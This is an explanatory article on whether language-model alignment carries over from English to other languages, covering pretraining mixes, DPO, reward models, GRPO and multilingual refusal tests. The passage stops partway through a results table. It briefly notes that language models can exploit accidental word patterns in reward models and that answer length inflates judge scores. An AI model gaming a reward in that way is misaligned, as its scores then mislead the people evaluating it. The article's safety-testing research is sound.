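# Does AI alignment carry over between languages? Training and testing language models beyond English

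## How language models are aligned and tested, and the part English plays

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible continuation of a passage. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as such predictors. Their developers then put them through alignment training, which makes them follow instructions, match human preferences and refuse harmful requests. People use these assistants in dozens of languages, but most of the data for alignment training and most of the tests of its effect are in English or come from English originals.

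This raises the question of whether a model that learned from English examples to refuse a harmful request also refuses it in Portuguese or Swahili. It also raises the question of whether a test score in Portuguese means the same as that score in English. Researchers see a model's behaviour only through tests, so a faulty test can make safe behaviour look unsafe, or the reverse.

### Pretraining on mixed-language text

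Training starts with pretraining. The network processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the text better. The text includes many languages in very unequal amounts. *MrBERT* (2026) gives a full breakdown for an encoder, a model that analyses text and does not chat. Of its 6.11 trillion tokens, 4.12 trillion (about two thirds) were English, 72 billion (1.2%) were Portuguese, and less than 1 billion were Welsh.

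Some training mixes contain a smaller share of English. In the one that *TokEval* (2026) describes, English web text made up 36.9% of the data and 30 other languages together made up 33.4%, though Russian had 266 times as much as Tamil. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a family of multilingual language models trained from the start on English, Portuguese and 18 other languages. Training on nine more, including Bengali and Nepali, began only after 4.1 trillion of the 5.1 trillion tokens.

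A high-resource language has a lot of text and labelled data available for training, and a low-resource language has little. Researchers often estimate this from a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) uses cut-offs from earlier work, which class a language as high-resource above 1% of pages, low-resource below 0.1%, and medium-resource in between. Web share is a rough guide because some languages have plenty of raw text but few labelled examples.

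### Fine-tuning, reward models and direct preference optimisation

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example prompts and the desired answers. Developers then usually train it on preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Suppose a user asks, in prompt x, how to get into a neighbour's wi-fi without the password. The preferred answer, y_w, is a refusal that suggests asking the neighbour, and the rejected answer, y_l, gives instructions for breaking in.

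The older method uses such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. Training assumes that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It raises the scores of the answers people preferred relative to those they rejected. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data.

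Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward function, a formula gives the best possible model under the drift penalty. They solved that formula for the reward. What comes out is a ratio of two probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is then for a single pair

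$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

and the full loss is the average over all pairs.

Here π_θ(y_w | x) is the probability that the model in training, with its current weights θ, gives to the polite refusal after the wi-fi prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, normally the one produced by SFT. A ratio above 1 means training has made an answer more likely. The developer chooses β, which controls how close the model stays to the reference.

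At the start both ratios equal 1, the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the break-in instructions, the bracket becomes 0.69, σ becomes 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.41. If the two probabilities moved the other way, the loss would rise to 1.10. Each training step pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can degenerate without this weighting.

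The formula contains the probabilities of two particular strings of text, and no term for harm or language. If all the pairs are in English (monolingual alignment), training acts directly only on English strings. Any change in the model's answer to the same wi-fi question in Portuguese happens because the same weights produce both answers. This effect of training in one language on the model's behavior in another is called cross-lingual transfer.

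### Why transfer is possible, and why it may fail

Parts of a multilingual model's internal processing are common to several languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) became active for smallness and oppositeness, and the model then answered in the language of the question. It shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a common account of such findings, in which the model maps the input language to a shared concept space, processes the concepts there, and maps the result to the output language. If the model recognises a request as harmful in that shared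 space, a refusal learned in English could carry over to Portuguese.

Languages can share representations inside a model even when English does not dominate the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese still had middle layers shared by all four languages. The amount of sharing does depend on the training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared English and Mandarin sentences with the same meaning and found almost no shared concepts beyond chance in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, but more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

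Sharing between languages is also incomplete. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 40 models, including bilingual models trained on English and one of eight other languages. Adding a second language shifted the positions of English concepts relative to one another, and the shift was larger than the differences between separate English-only training runs.

Yoo and colleagues studied something closer to alignment. For each of 31 languages, they computed the direction in one model's activity that separates its ordinary assistant state from states in which it plays a role. The model was Qwen3-32B. They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages and 0.577 for low-resource ones. Noise explains little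 of this variation, since two independent runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. However, no human checked the machine translations behind these figures, and a difference in geometry does not by itself show that a model will behave less safely.

Researchers most often attribute poor transfer to too little pretraining text. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that most attributed the problem to pretraining, which leaves safety-relevant knowledge concentrated in high-resource languages. Alignment training has little to build on in languages the model barely represents.

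Tokenization adds to this. Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that sequences that are frequent in the tokenizer's training text become single tokens, while rare ones stay in short pieces, sometimes single bytes. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the number of tokens per word, so a ten-word sentence that takes 40 tokens has a fertility of 4. Expressing the same meaning can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another, and users cannot change that, because the vocabulary is part of the model. Lemofouet and colleagues connect fragmented words with weaker representations of meaning and less reliable refusals.

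Some harms are specific to a region. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur for people of Asian descent whom others see as having taken on Western values. If English alignment data don't include this use of the word, they teach the model nothing about it that could transfer to another language, however well the model knows that language.

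### What the tests measure

The standard safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of requests that get a harmful answer, so 30 harmful answers to 200 requests give an ASR of 15%. A lower ASR is safer. Language consistency is the share of answers written in the language of the prompt. It needs separate attention because a safety score can count a refusal as a full success even if the model refuses a Portuguese request in English, which a Portuguese speaker may not consider a full success.

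Most non-English tests are translated benchmarks, adapted from an existing test that is usually in English. XSafety is a careful example. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), its makers machine-translated 2,800 prompts on 14 safety issues to cover ten languages, including English, and had professionals proofread the result twice. In a random check of a tenth of the translations, over 99% passed. Many test makers do far less. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, reports that automatic translation often brings shifts of meaning, grammatical errors and content that is irrelevant to the culture in question. Proofreading can fix the first two problems, but testing for a local slur that no English author thought of requires a native benchmark, written from the start in the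 language it tests. Scores from two native benchmarks are harder to compare, because the questions differ and may account for any gap.

Testing a model also requires grading its answers. Slightly more than half of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed used a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Humans did all the grading in only four studies. Automatic graders also have problems with language. For example, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, gives significantly different scores depending on the language.

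A judge that is less accurate in one language can hide a real failure of transfer or create a false one. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 requests in English and 30 of 100 in Yoruba, but the judge recognises all the harmful answers in English and only a third of those in Yoruba, the measured ASR is 10% in both languages. If the model instead gives 10 harmful answers in each language, and the judge recognises them all but also mistakes 20 garbled, harmless Yoruba answers for harmful ones, the measured ASR is 10% in English and 30% in Yoruba. This second error is a realistic concern. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that tests with free-text answers confuse unsafe behaviour with grammatical breakdown in languages a model handles badly.

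Averages also hide failures in individual languages. Yong and colleagues re-examined published harmlessness scores in ten languages, where a higher score means safer. The model Vicuna averaged 69.3, but scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score was worse (62.6 against 70.1).

### Correlation

Several of the experiments on transfer and on test quality report correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that describe how closely two quantities move together. Take five invented languages:

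| Language | Share of training text (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 70 |
| D | 4 | 80 |
| E | 40 | 90 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points are to a straight line. To calculate it, we multiply each language's two deviations from the column averages, add up the products (800 here), and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations (1,130 and 1,000). The result is 0.75, because language E is far from any line through the others. Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same calculation to ranks. The languages are in the same order in both columns, so ρ is exactly 1.

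If D and E swap their safety scores, ρ falls only to 0.9, while r drops to 0.41. With only five points, a ρ of 0.9 or more would also occur by chance about once in 24 tries, since 5 of the 120 possible orders of the scores give a value that high.

Yoo and colleagues report a correlation of ρ = 0.774, across 30 languages, between a language's share of Common Crawl and the agreement of its assistant direction with the English one. Chinese is an exception, with an agreement of only 0.62, although it has a large share of the web and the model comes from a Chinese developer.

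### How far English dominates

Yong and colleagues made the most direct count of safety research by language. They searched the main computational linguistics conferences and their workshops for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and recorded by hand which languages each one studied.

| Year | English only | All other papers | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
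| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

They describe a widening gap, which grew from 5 papers to 83. The English-only share, in the last column, shows no such trend and has stayed near three quarters or above as the field grew. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they had studied.

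The proportion is the same for datasets. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. More recent work suggests some change. Krasnodębska and colleagues see a clear rise in studies beyond English from late 2023, although only 11 of the 43 studies they cover propose a remedy, and most of the others only measure the problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) presents safety training data built from templates, with 87,602 harmful prompts in English and nearly as many, 81,629, in Amharic. The gap is wider for harmless prompts, with 12,062 in English and 5,008 in Amharic.

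Less is public about the leading commercial models. Yong and colleagues read the system reports that developers had published for 24 of the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) in more than one language. Developers may do more than their reports mention, and the count dates from the first half of 2025, before the current generation of models. Neither of the two 2026 reviews repeats the count.

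## Preferences learned in English and used in other languages

Alignment training affects how well a model answers ordinary requests as well as which requests it refuses. Researchers noticed early on that its effect on ordinary answers carried over between languages. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made by tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences. A language classifier labelled about 96% of the data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. InstructGPT still followed instructions in other languages, which GPT-3 rarely did without careful prompting.

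Ouyang and colleagues were cautious about this. They showed a few examples but did not measure the behaviour, and they noticed that the model "often produces an output in English even when the instruction is in another language". It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the English data, since the small remainder of the data included prompts in at least 20 other languages.

### Reward models used outside their own language

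Later experiments tested the preference data separately. Researchers trained a reward model on preferences in one language and used it to improve answers in another. This could save a lot of money, because human preference judgements are expensive to collect.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tried it in April 2024 on summaries in six languages and on chats in three. People had rated the data in each language separately, so the preferences did not come from translations. The simpler of the two procedures, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A judge then compares this answer with an ordinary one from the same model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rates for summaries were:

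| Language of the summaries | Reward model in the same language (%) | English reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 |
| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 |

The English reward model did better than the local one in all five languages, and again when GPT-4 was the judge. Human judges evaluated fewer cases. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the other procedure, people preferred the new Spanish summaries in 65.9% of comparisons when the English reward model guided training and in 62.7% when the Spanish one did. In chats, the Spanish reward model improved English answers more than the English one did (71.4% against 67.6%), and it also did better in Spanish (56.4% against 52.0%). Each chat figure is based on 100 comparisons and has a margin of error of nine or ten points.

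Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns accidental patterns from its training data, such as giving certain words higher scores. A language model that writes in the same language can exploit these patterns, but one that writes in another language rarely produces those words. Their evidence is slight, since a simple count of words explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages.

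Another, more ordinary explanation for the English column is the amount of training data. The English reward model learned from 14,031 rated summaries, and the others from between 7,679 and 8,741. But this cannot fully explain the results, because the Vietnamese reward model was the most useful of the six for reinforcement learning on English summaries, even though in Vietnamese it was hardly better than always guessing the more common rating. Wu and colleagues could not use grammar, relatedness or the amount of pretraining text to predict which pairs of languages would work well.

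*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, July 2024) examined how much preference data in additional languages helps. Training on English preferences alone improved answers in languages outside the training data. With five training languages instead of one, the best win rate in those languages rose from 46.3% to 54.9%. Ties count separately from wins and losses, so a win rate below 50% can still mean an improvement.

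In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (October 2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues compared English and local reward models trained on the same content. They collected 86,000 preference items from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, using two three-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

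For the test, they translated RewardBench into the same four languages and called the result Multilingual RewardBench. RewardBench is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model rates the better answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Test language | Llama, local data | Llama, English data | Qwen, local data | Qwen, English data |
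|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English reward models were ahead in every language, by an average of 3.2 points with Qwen and 4.8 with Llama. Much of this lead comes from the reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and programming. In Chinese, the English version of Llama was 26.7 points ahead on reasoning but 14.0 points behind on ordinary chat. Without the reasoning questions, the average lead across both models falls from 4.0 points to about 1.5, and in Chinese the English models fall behind.

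Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model. They had Qwen2.5-7B write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained Qwen on these pairs with DPO. Training with the English reward model raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points (in Spanish), and in all four languages it worked at least as well as training with the local reward model.

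They attribute the English advantage to English training changing the model's internal states less. When they passed the same text in five languages through each reward model, the internal states were most similar across languages in the Korean-trained models. The English-trained models stayed closest to the original model, whose internal states differed more between languages.

### Whether translation explains the English advantage

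The experiment by Hong and colleagues may have favored the English reward models, because they were trained on original text and the others on machine translations of it. A Spanish reward model may do worse only because it was trained on clumsy Spanish. The test was also translated from English, so it contained no preferences particular to Korean or Chinese speakers and could not show whether an English reward model would miss them.

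The paper's results with larger models support the objection. For reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average English lead shrinks to about 0.4 points, and in Spanish the local reward model is ahead (81.0 versus 80.1). If English preferences were inherently better, it would be unclear why the lead nearly vanishes in a larger model. A larger model may cope better with noisy translations, or it may already know the four languages better.

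Wu and colleagues used ratings from people working in each language, so the objection does not apply to them. They also measured the effect of translation by translating each language's ratings into each of the others and training new reward models on the result. Across 30 pairs of languages, these models reached an average win rate of 57.5%, slightly below the 58.8% for reward models whose preference data did not include the target language.

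Together, the two studies show that English preferences are usable in these other languages. They don't show that English preferences are better than local ones of the same quantity and quality, because Hong and colleagues' local data was worse than their English data, and Wu and colleagues had less local data than English data. Neither study trained or tested a reward model in a low-resource language.

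### Preferences read from a model's own probabilities

A model trained with DPO can also be used as a reward model. An answer's score is the term β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the DPO loss, which is high if preference training has made that answer more likely.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used DPO's implicit reward to carry preferences from English into other languages. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been trained with DPO only in English. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. To score a Spanish answer, they computed the reward using the English version of the prompt, plus an instruction to reply only in Spanish. This kept the prompt in the language in which the model had learned its preferences. They then paired the highest-scoring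 and lowest-scoring answers for the next round of DPO.

Two rounds improved the average win rate by 12.72%, or by 5.97% after correcting for answer length. The difference suggests that the model's answers also grew longer, which judges tend to reward.

Yang and colleagues then took 100 answer pairs per language and compared the scores with GPT-4o's choices. Across the four non-English languages, their method agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 65% of the pairs. Agreement was 56% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer, and 47%, no better than chance, when they translated the answer into English before scoring it.

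This comparison included a conventional reward model trained on the votes of real users in many languages, which agreed with GPT-4o on 62% of the pairs. The result is weak evidence that preferences from English can match those people expressed in their own languages. The three-point difference is within the sampling error of 400 pairs, and the pairs came from the method under test, which had chosen the answers furthest apart on its own scale.

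### CroCo: ranking a model's own answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (May 2026) tested whether a reward model with English-only preference data is enough for DPO in several European languages. Their method, cross-lingual contrastive preference tuning (CroCo), starts with 20,000 English prompts and their machine translations into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model being trained writes 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores them. Its preference data were all in English, but it is built on Qwen3-8B, which is multilingual.

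The preferred answer y_w is the one with the highest score R. The rejected answer y_l is usually not the lowest. It is the one closest to two standard deviations below the average:

$$y_w = \arg\max_{y} R(x,y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y} \left| R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x) \right|$$

where μ_x is the mean and σ_x the standard deviation of the 64 scores for prompt x. Suppose that the answers to a Danish prompt have a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The target is then 4. If the three worst answers score 4.2, 1 and −5, the answer with 4.2 becomes the rejected one. Earlier work in English had found that pairs of this kind teach a model more than pairs of the best and the very worst answer. The rejected answer should still be a recognisable attempt at the task, although in one of the published examples, a question about a drain plug, the answer at this level had drifted off into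 self-driving vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues expected this to work in other languages because DPO requires only a judgment of which of two answers is better. If the reward model scores every Danish answer five points too low, the mean also falls by five, and the same two answers are selected as the pair. The reward model has to rank Danish answers sensibly against each other, but its Danish scores need not be comparable with its English ones.

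Skywork-Reward-V2 seems to rank answers well enough. On M-RewardBench, a different team's translation of RewardBench into 23 languages, it picks the better answer 88.2% of the time on average. But Zhang and colleagues did not check its ranking in each language on the answers they used.

The argument is weaker for training on all seven languages together, because the preferred and rejected answers in that dataset can be in different languages. Scoring every Danish answer five points too low would then matter. In practice, the average scores of EuroLLM-9B, the larger of the two models trained, differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, while scores within each language had a spread of about 6 points.

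#### Results in fourteen languages

Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B (nine billion parameters) and aya-3B (three billion). They tested the models in the seven training languages and in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the preference data. They also trained separate models for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. The table gives the change in points on EuroEval, a set of fixed-answer tests of reading comprehension, knowledge and grammar. For comparison, it includes results for supervised fine-tuning on the translated example answers.

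| Language | EuroLLM-9B, SFT in all seven | EuroLLM-9B, CroCo in one language | EuroLLM-9B, CroCo in all seven | aya-3B, CroCo in one language | aya-3B, CroCo in all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −8.5 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Dutch | −6.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| English | −3.9 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| French | −6.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| German | −3.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
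| Italian | −9.9 | +3.6 | −1.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | −4.8 | −1.3 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, CroCo did almost no damage, but its gains are small. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 cases, mostly by about a point or less. For aya-3B, Zhang and colleagues claim 11 improvements out of 14, but their results table contains 7, and none of the changes is larger than 0.6 points. Portuguese improved by 0.4 points without any Portuguese training data, Norwegian by 0.5 and Swedish by 0.2.

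The improvement is clearer in free-text answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on m-ArenaHard 2.1, which has 498 prompts per language on coding, creative writing and mathematics. When a Qwen model compared each model's answers from before and after training, the trained EuroLLM-9B won between 53.8% (Danish) and 58.4% (Dutch) of comparisons, and the trained aya-3B won between 55.5% (English) and 66.3% (Dutch). EuroLLM-9B also improved in all four low-resource languages.

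The gains for EuroLLM-9B were smaller under a second judge, Mistral's Magistral, which also preferred the untrained aya-3B model in English and Danish. Magistral is less accurate than the Qwen judge on M-RewardBench (78.9% against 90.8%), which is a reason to trust it less. But the Qwen judge comes from the same family as the reward model, so the two may share preferences that people do not have, and no human graded the answers.

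#### English-only training, outside answers and the language of the prompt

In their most direct test of transfer, Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM-9B with English pairs only and tested it in the other six languages. The English pairs raised scores by 1.8 points in Danish, 0.9 in German, and 0.2 each in Spanish and French, but lowered them by 0.1 in Dutch and 0.7 in Italian. Pairs in the test language did better in four of the six languages and had a larger average gain (0.9 points against 0.4). But that larger average depends on Italian, which has only three test sets and whose scores vary erratically throughout the experiments. Without Italian, the English pairs have the larger average gain (0.6 points against 0.3).

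The answers in CroCo come from the model being trained, which Zhang and colleagues consider essential. If the model would hardly ever have written either answer in a pair, changing their probabilities has little effect on what it writes. To test this, they trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from aya-3B. With all seven languages in the training data, the average gain was 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 when EuroLLM-9B trained on its own answers, and scores fell slightly in English, Dutch and Italian.

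The paper concludes that the origin of the answers matters and their quality does not. The experiment cannot separate origin from quality, because the only outside answers came from a smaller and weaker model. The difference in results is also small. Answers from a stronger outside model would have been a better test.

The language of the prompt had a larger effect. When the two answers in a pair are in different languages, the prompt can be in the language of either one. EuroLLM-9B did best when the prompt was in the language of the preferred answer. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer, the model's French score fell by 4.7 points, and its scores in every other language except Italian fell too. This is expected from the DPO formula, because a French prompt with a rejected French answer and a preferred Danish one trains the model, among other things, not to answer French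 prompts in French.

All fourteen languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, and most have plenty of text available. No one has yet tested whether an English-trained reward model would rank answers in Bengali or Amharic well enough for CroCo.

### GRPO: checkable answers in eleven languages

Alignment training increasingly includes tasks for which a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and these need no reward model. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others in its group. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and answer i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage is the difference from the group's average:

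$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Task difficulty therefore has to suit the model in each language, because a puzzle it sometimes solves in English may be one it never solves in Telugu.

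*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest study of transfer under this method. It uses puzzles in arithmetic, logic, geometry and games, generated by a program that can produce them in 14 languages and adjust the difficulty as the model improves. The researchers trained nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, with one to eight billion parameters. Each model had twelve separate training runs, one in each of eleven languages and one with all eleven mixed. Italian, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese were used only for testing. The reward depends on correct answers and not on human preferences, so the study measures how reasoning skill transfers.

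Most of the gain carried over between languages on the types of puzzle the models had trained on. Training in Spanish raised French scores by 24.6 points, compared with 25.6 for training in French. Swahili scores depended much more on training in the same language. Swahili training raised them by 32.2 points, while training in Telugu, the next best language, raised them by only 20.5.

On types of puzzle that were new to the models, the gains were smaller and the training language mattered less. This is a part of the full matrix, with gains in points averaged over the nine models:

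| Trained in | English | Spanish | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili | Brazilian Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.1 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Spanish | 8.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Russian | 8.7 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Bengali | 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Telugu | 6.5 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Swahili | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
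| All eleven | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

English training helped Brazilian Portuguese (9.3) as much as it helped English (9.1), and Russian training helped it slightly more. Swahili gained the least from almost every training language, including the mix of all eleven. It was also the least useful language to train in, followed closely by Telugu.

#### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

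These models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the runs above, a correct answer earned an extra reward if its reasoning was in English. Dobler and colleagues also ran versions that rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt, which lets users read and check it. They used this reward only where the untrained model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning, because a reward can only reinforce behavior that already occurs. When tested in their training language, models with the English reward reasoned in English 90.7% of the time, and models with the native-language reward reasoned in the prompt's language 94.9% of the time.

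Models did better when they reasoned in English, but in the training languages the advantage was only 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. Earlier studies of models with little or no training in native-language reasoning had reported losses of ten points or more. The advantage was small for French, German, Chinese and Japanese and much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. A model that reasons poorly in Swahili can partly compensate by reasoning in English, but many Swahili speakers cannot follow the resulting explanation.

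#### Losses that the averages hide

The averages hide some severe losses. After Qwen3 models that had already been through alignment training were trained on Swahili or Telugu puzzles, their scores collapsed on tasks with English content, such as sorting English words. Scores on the same tasks in the training language did not collapse, and training on puzzles in any of the other nine languages did not cause this problem.

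Losses on hard mathematics were more widespread. Across the eleven single-language runs, Qwen3-4B gained an average of half a point on easy mathematics in languages other than the training language, but lost an average of 20.7 points on hard mathematics. Training on English prompts avoided most of this loss, while the mixed run, which used a smaller share of English, avoided less of it. The versions of Qwen3 without alignment training started with much less skill in hard mathematics, so they had less to lose, and they improved.

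Dobler and colleagues left out the drift penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point. They think including it might have reduced these losses, though it probably would have made gains elsewhere smaller. They also ran each combination of model and language only once, with the same settings, so the size of any single loss is uncertain.

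## Refusal training in one language, tested in twelve

The experiments described so far trained models to give better answers. To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise what the user intends and withhold an answer it could give. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Aleksandra Krasnodębska, Wojciech Kusa and Aldo Lipani tested whether this ability carries over between languages. They took two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), whose refusals someone else had removed, and retrained them with DPO on refusals in different sets of languages. They then counted harmful answers in 12 European languages.

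They conclude that refusal training in English alone is insufficient. Their results support this for the 70B model but not for the 8B model.

### The RefusEU dataset

The researchers built their own dataset, RefusEU, which covers six languages they class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The paper does not specify the variety of Portuguese, but its one published example uses Brazilian spelling.

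The researchers began with Polish descriptions of crimes and writing styles and machine-translated these into the other languages. A language model then wrote more than 100,000 harmful questions in each language. The questions cover 14 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and election fraud, and many use a particular style, such as slang or role play. One Slovenian question asks how to fill in a false insurance claim. The model wrote each language's questions separately rather than translating them, so some languages may have harder questions than others.

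The researchers kept only the questions that two guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) both labelled unsafe. For each question, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal, which became the preferred answer, and the 70B model without refusals wrote the rejected answer. This produced over 4,000 preference pairs per language. The researchers set aside 1,400 prompts per language for testing, 100 in each category, and kept 2,889 pairs for training. The training pairs are spread unevenly across categories, with 350 on violent crime and 35 on suicide and self-harm.

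One researcher read machine translations of 100 pairs per language. All the preferred answers were safe refusals. The researcher judged 96 of the rejected answers dangerous in Polish, 89 in Portuguese and only 57 in German, where 28 did not answer the question. German pairs therefore often contrast a refusal with an evasive answer, so they teach the model less about harm.

The same two guard models graded the test answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. This is somewhat circular, because the tested models learned from pairs that these graders had selected. The paper reports no human check of the test grades.

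### English alone compared with more languages

The four main training sets were the English set (2,889 pairs), the high-resource set (17,334), the set without English (31,779) and the balanced set with all twelve languages (34,668). The table gives the average ASR in percent. Before retraining, both models answered most of the harmful requests.

| Model and test languages | Before | English only | Six high-resource | All but English | All twelve |
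|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, high-resource | 59.77 | 1.76 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| 8B, low-resource | 58.99 | 3.29 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 5.98 |
| 8B, all languages | 59.38 | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.13 | 3.52 |
| 70B, high-resource | 67.17 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
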